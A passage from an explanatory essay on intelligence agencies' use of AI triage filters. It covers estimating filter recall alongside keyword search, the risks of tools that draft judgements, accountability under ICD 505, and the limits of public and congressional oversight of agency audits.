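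This assumes that the team must choose between testing the filter and using it, but it could do both by running the filter beside its keyword search from the first day. Suppose the filter catches 28 of the 40 relevant items that the keyword search finds. That suggests a recall of 28/40, or 70 per cent, and the other 12 are examples of misses that nobody had to search the rejected pile to find. The estimate will be too high if both methods find the same easy items, but it uses work that the team is already doing. If the team had time to read both lists, it would also find 82 relevant items a day (40 + 70 − 28).

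The arithmetic also treats every item as equally valuable, and it applies only to material that would otherwise go unread. A tool that drafts key judgements replaces work that people were already doing, so it can introduce errors they would not have made. Agencies have good reason to quickly adopt software that ranks unread material, provided they keep the rejected items searchable, but much less reason to hurry with software that writes conclusions or deletes low-ranked items.

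The case for rigour rests partly on the purpose of intelligence services. The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform*, an opinion article, argues that others may optimise for speed, scale and profit, but intelligence agencies must contribute sound methods. A minister can already get a fast answer from a commercial chatbot, and an agency that offers the same service on a classified network adds secret data but little judgement.

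Faster adoption of AI could also let policymakers bypass analysts. The Cipher Brief article *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It* describes platforms that let policymakers question intelligence directly, so that intelligence becomes the environment in which they make decisions. The article expects trusted judgement and validation to become more valuable as information moves faster, and warns against modernising parts of the system at different speeds. ICD 505 makes intelligence staff accountable for analysis that draws on AI, but it is hard to say which member of staff would be accountable if a minister typed a question into such a platform and acted on the answer.

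### What outsiders cannot check

The public can read ICD 505 but cannot find out how well agencies follow it. Agency staff review the audits, agencies report waivers to the intelligence community's chief AI officer, and ODNI's civil liberties officer reports to the Director at least once a year. The directive does not require anyone to publish the results. Under NSPM-11, officials must write a classified annex, and they will publish the new test methods only "where appropriate".

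Even the profession's own debate is only partly public. The CIA prepares its journal mainly for government officials, and complete issues may remain classified. The public gets unclassified extracts, which express their writers' own views (Studies in Intelligence, 2026). Edmondson's warning therefore shows that a serving analyst is worried about speed, but it does not show whether his agency has measured the problem.

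Some of this secrecy is necessary. If a service revealed that its filter caught 90 per cent of relevant messages in one language and 30 per cent in another, an opponent would know which language to use. But the service could publish how many filters it had tested for missed items, and how many waivers were in force, without naming a tool or a target. The rate at which staff overturned automated findings would be harder to interpret, because a low rate could mean either that the software was good or that nobody was checking.

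Inspectors general and the congressional intelligence committees can see classified records, so they are better placed to ask what each filter's estimated recall is and how the agency obtained the estimate. They would need to ask for both specifically. Audit reports alone might not contain either, because ICD 505 allows an agency to audit a filter without looking at anything the filter rejected.
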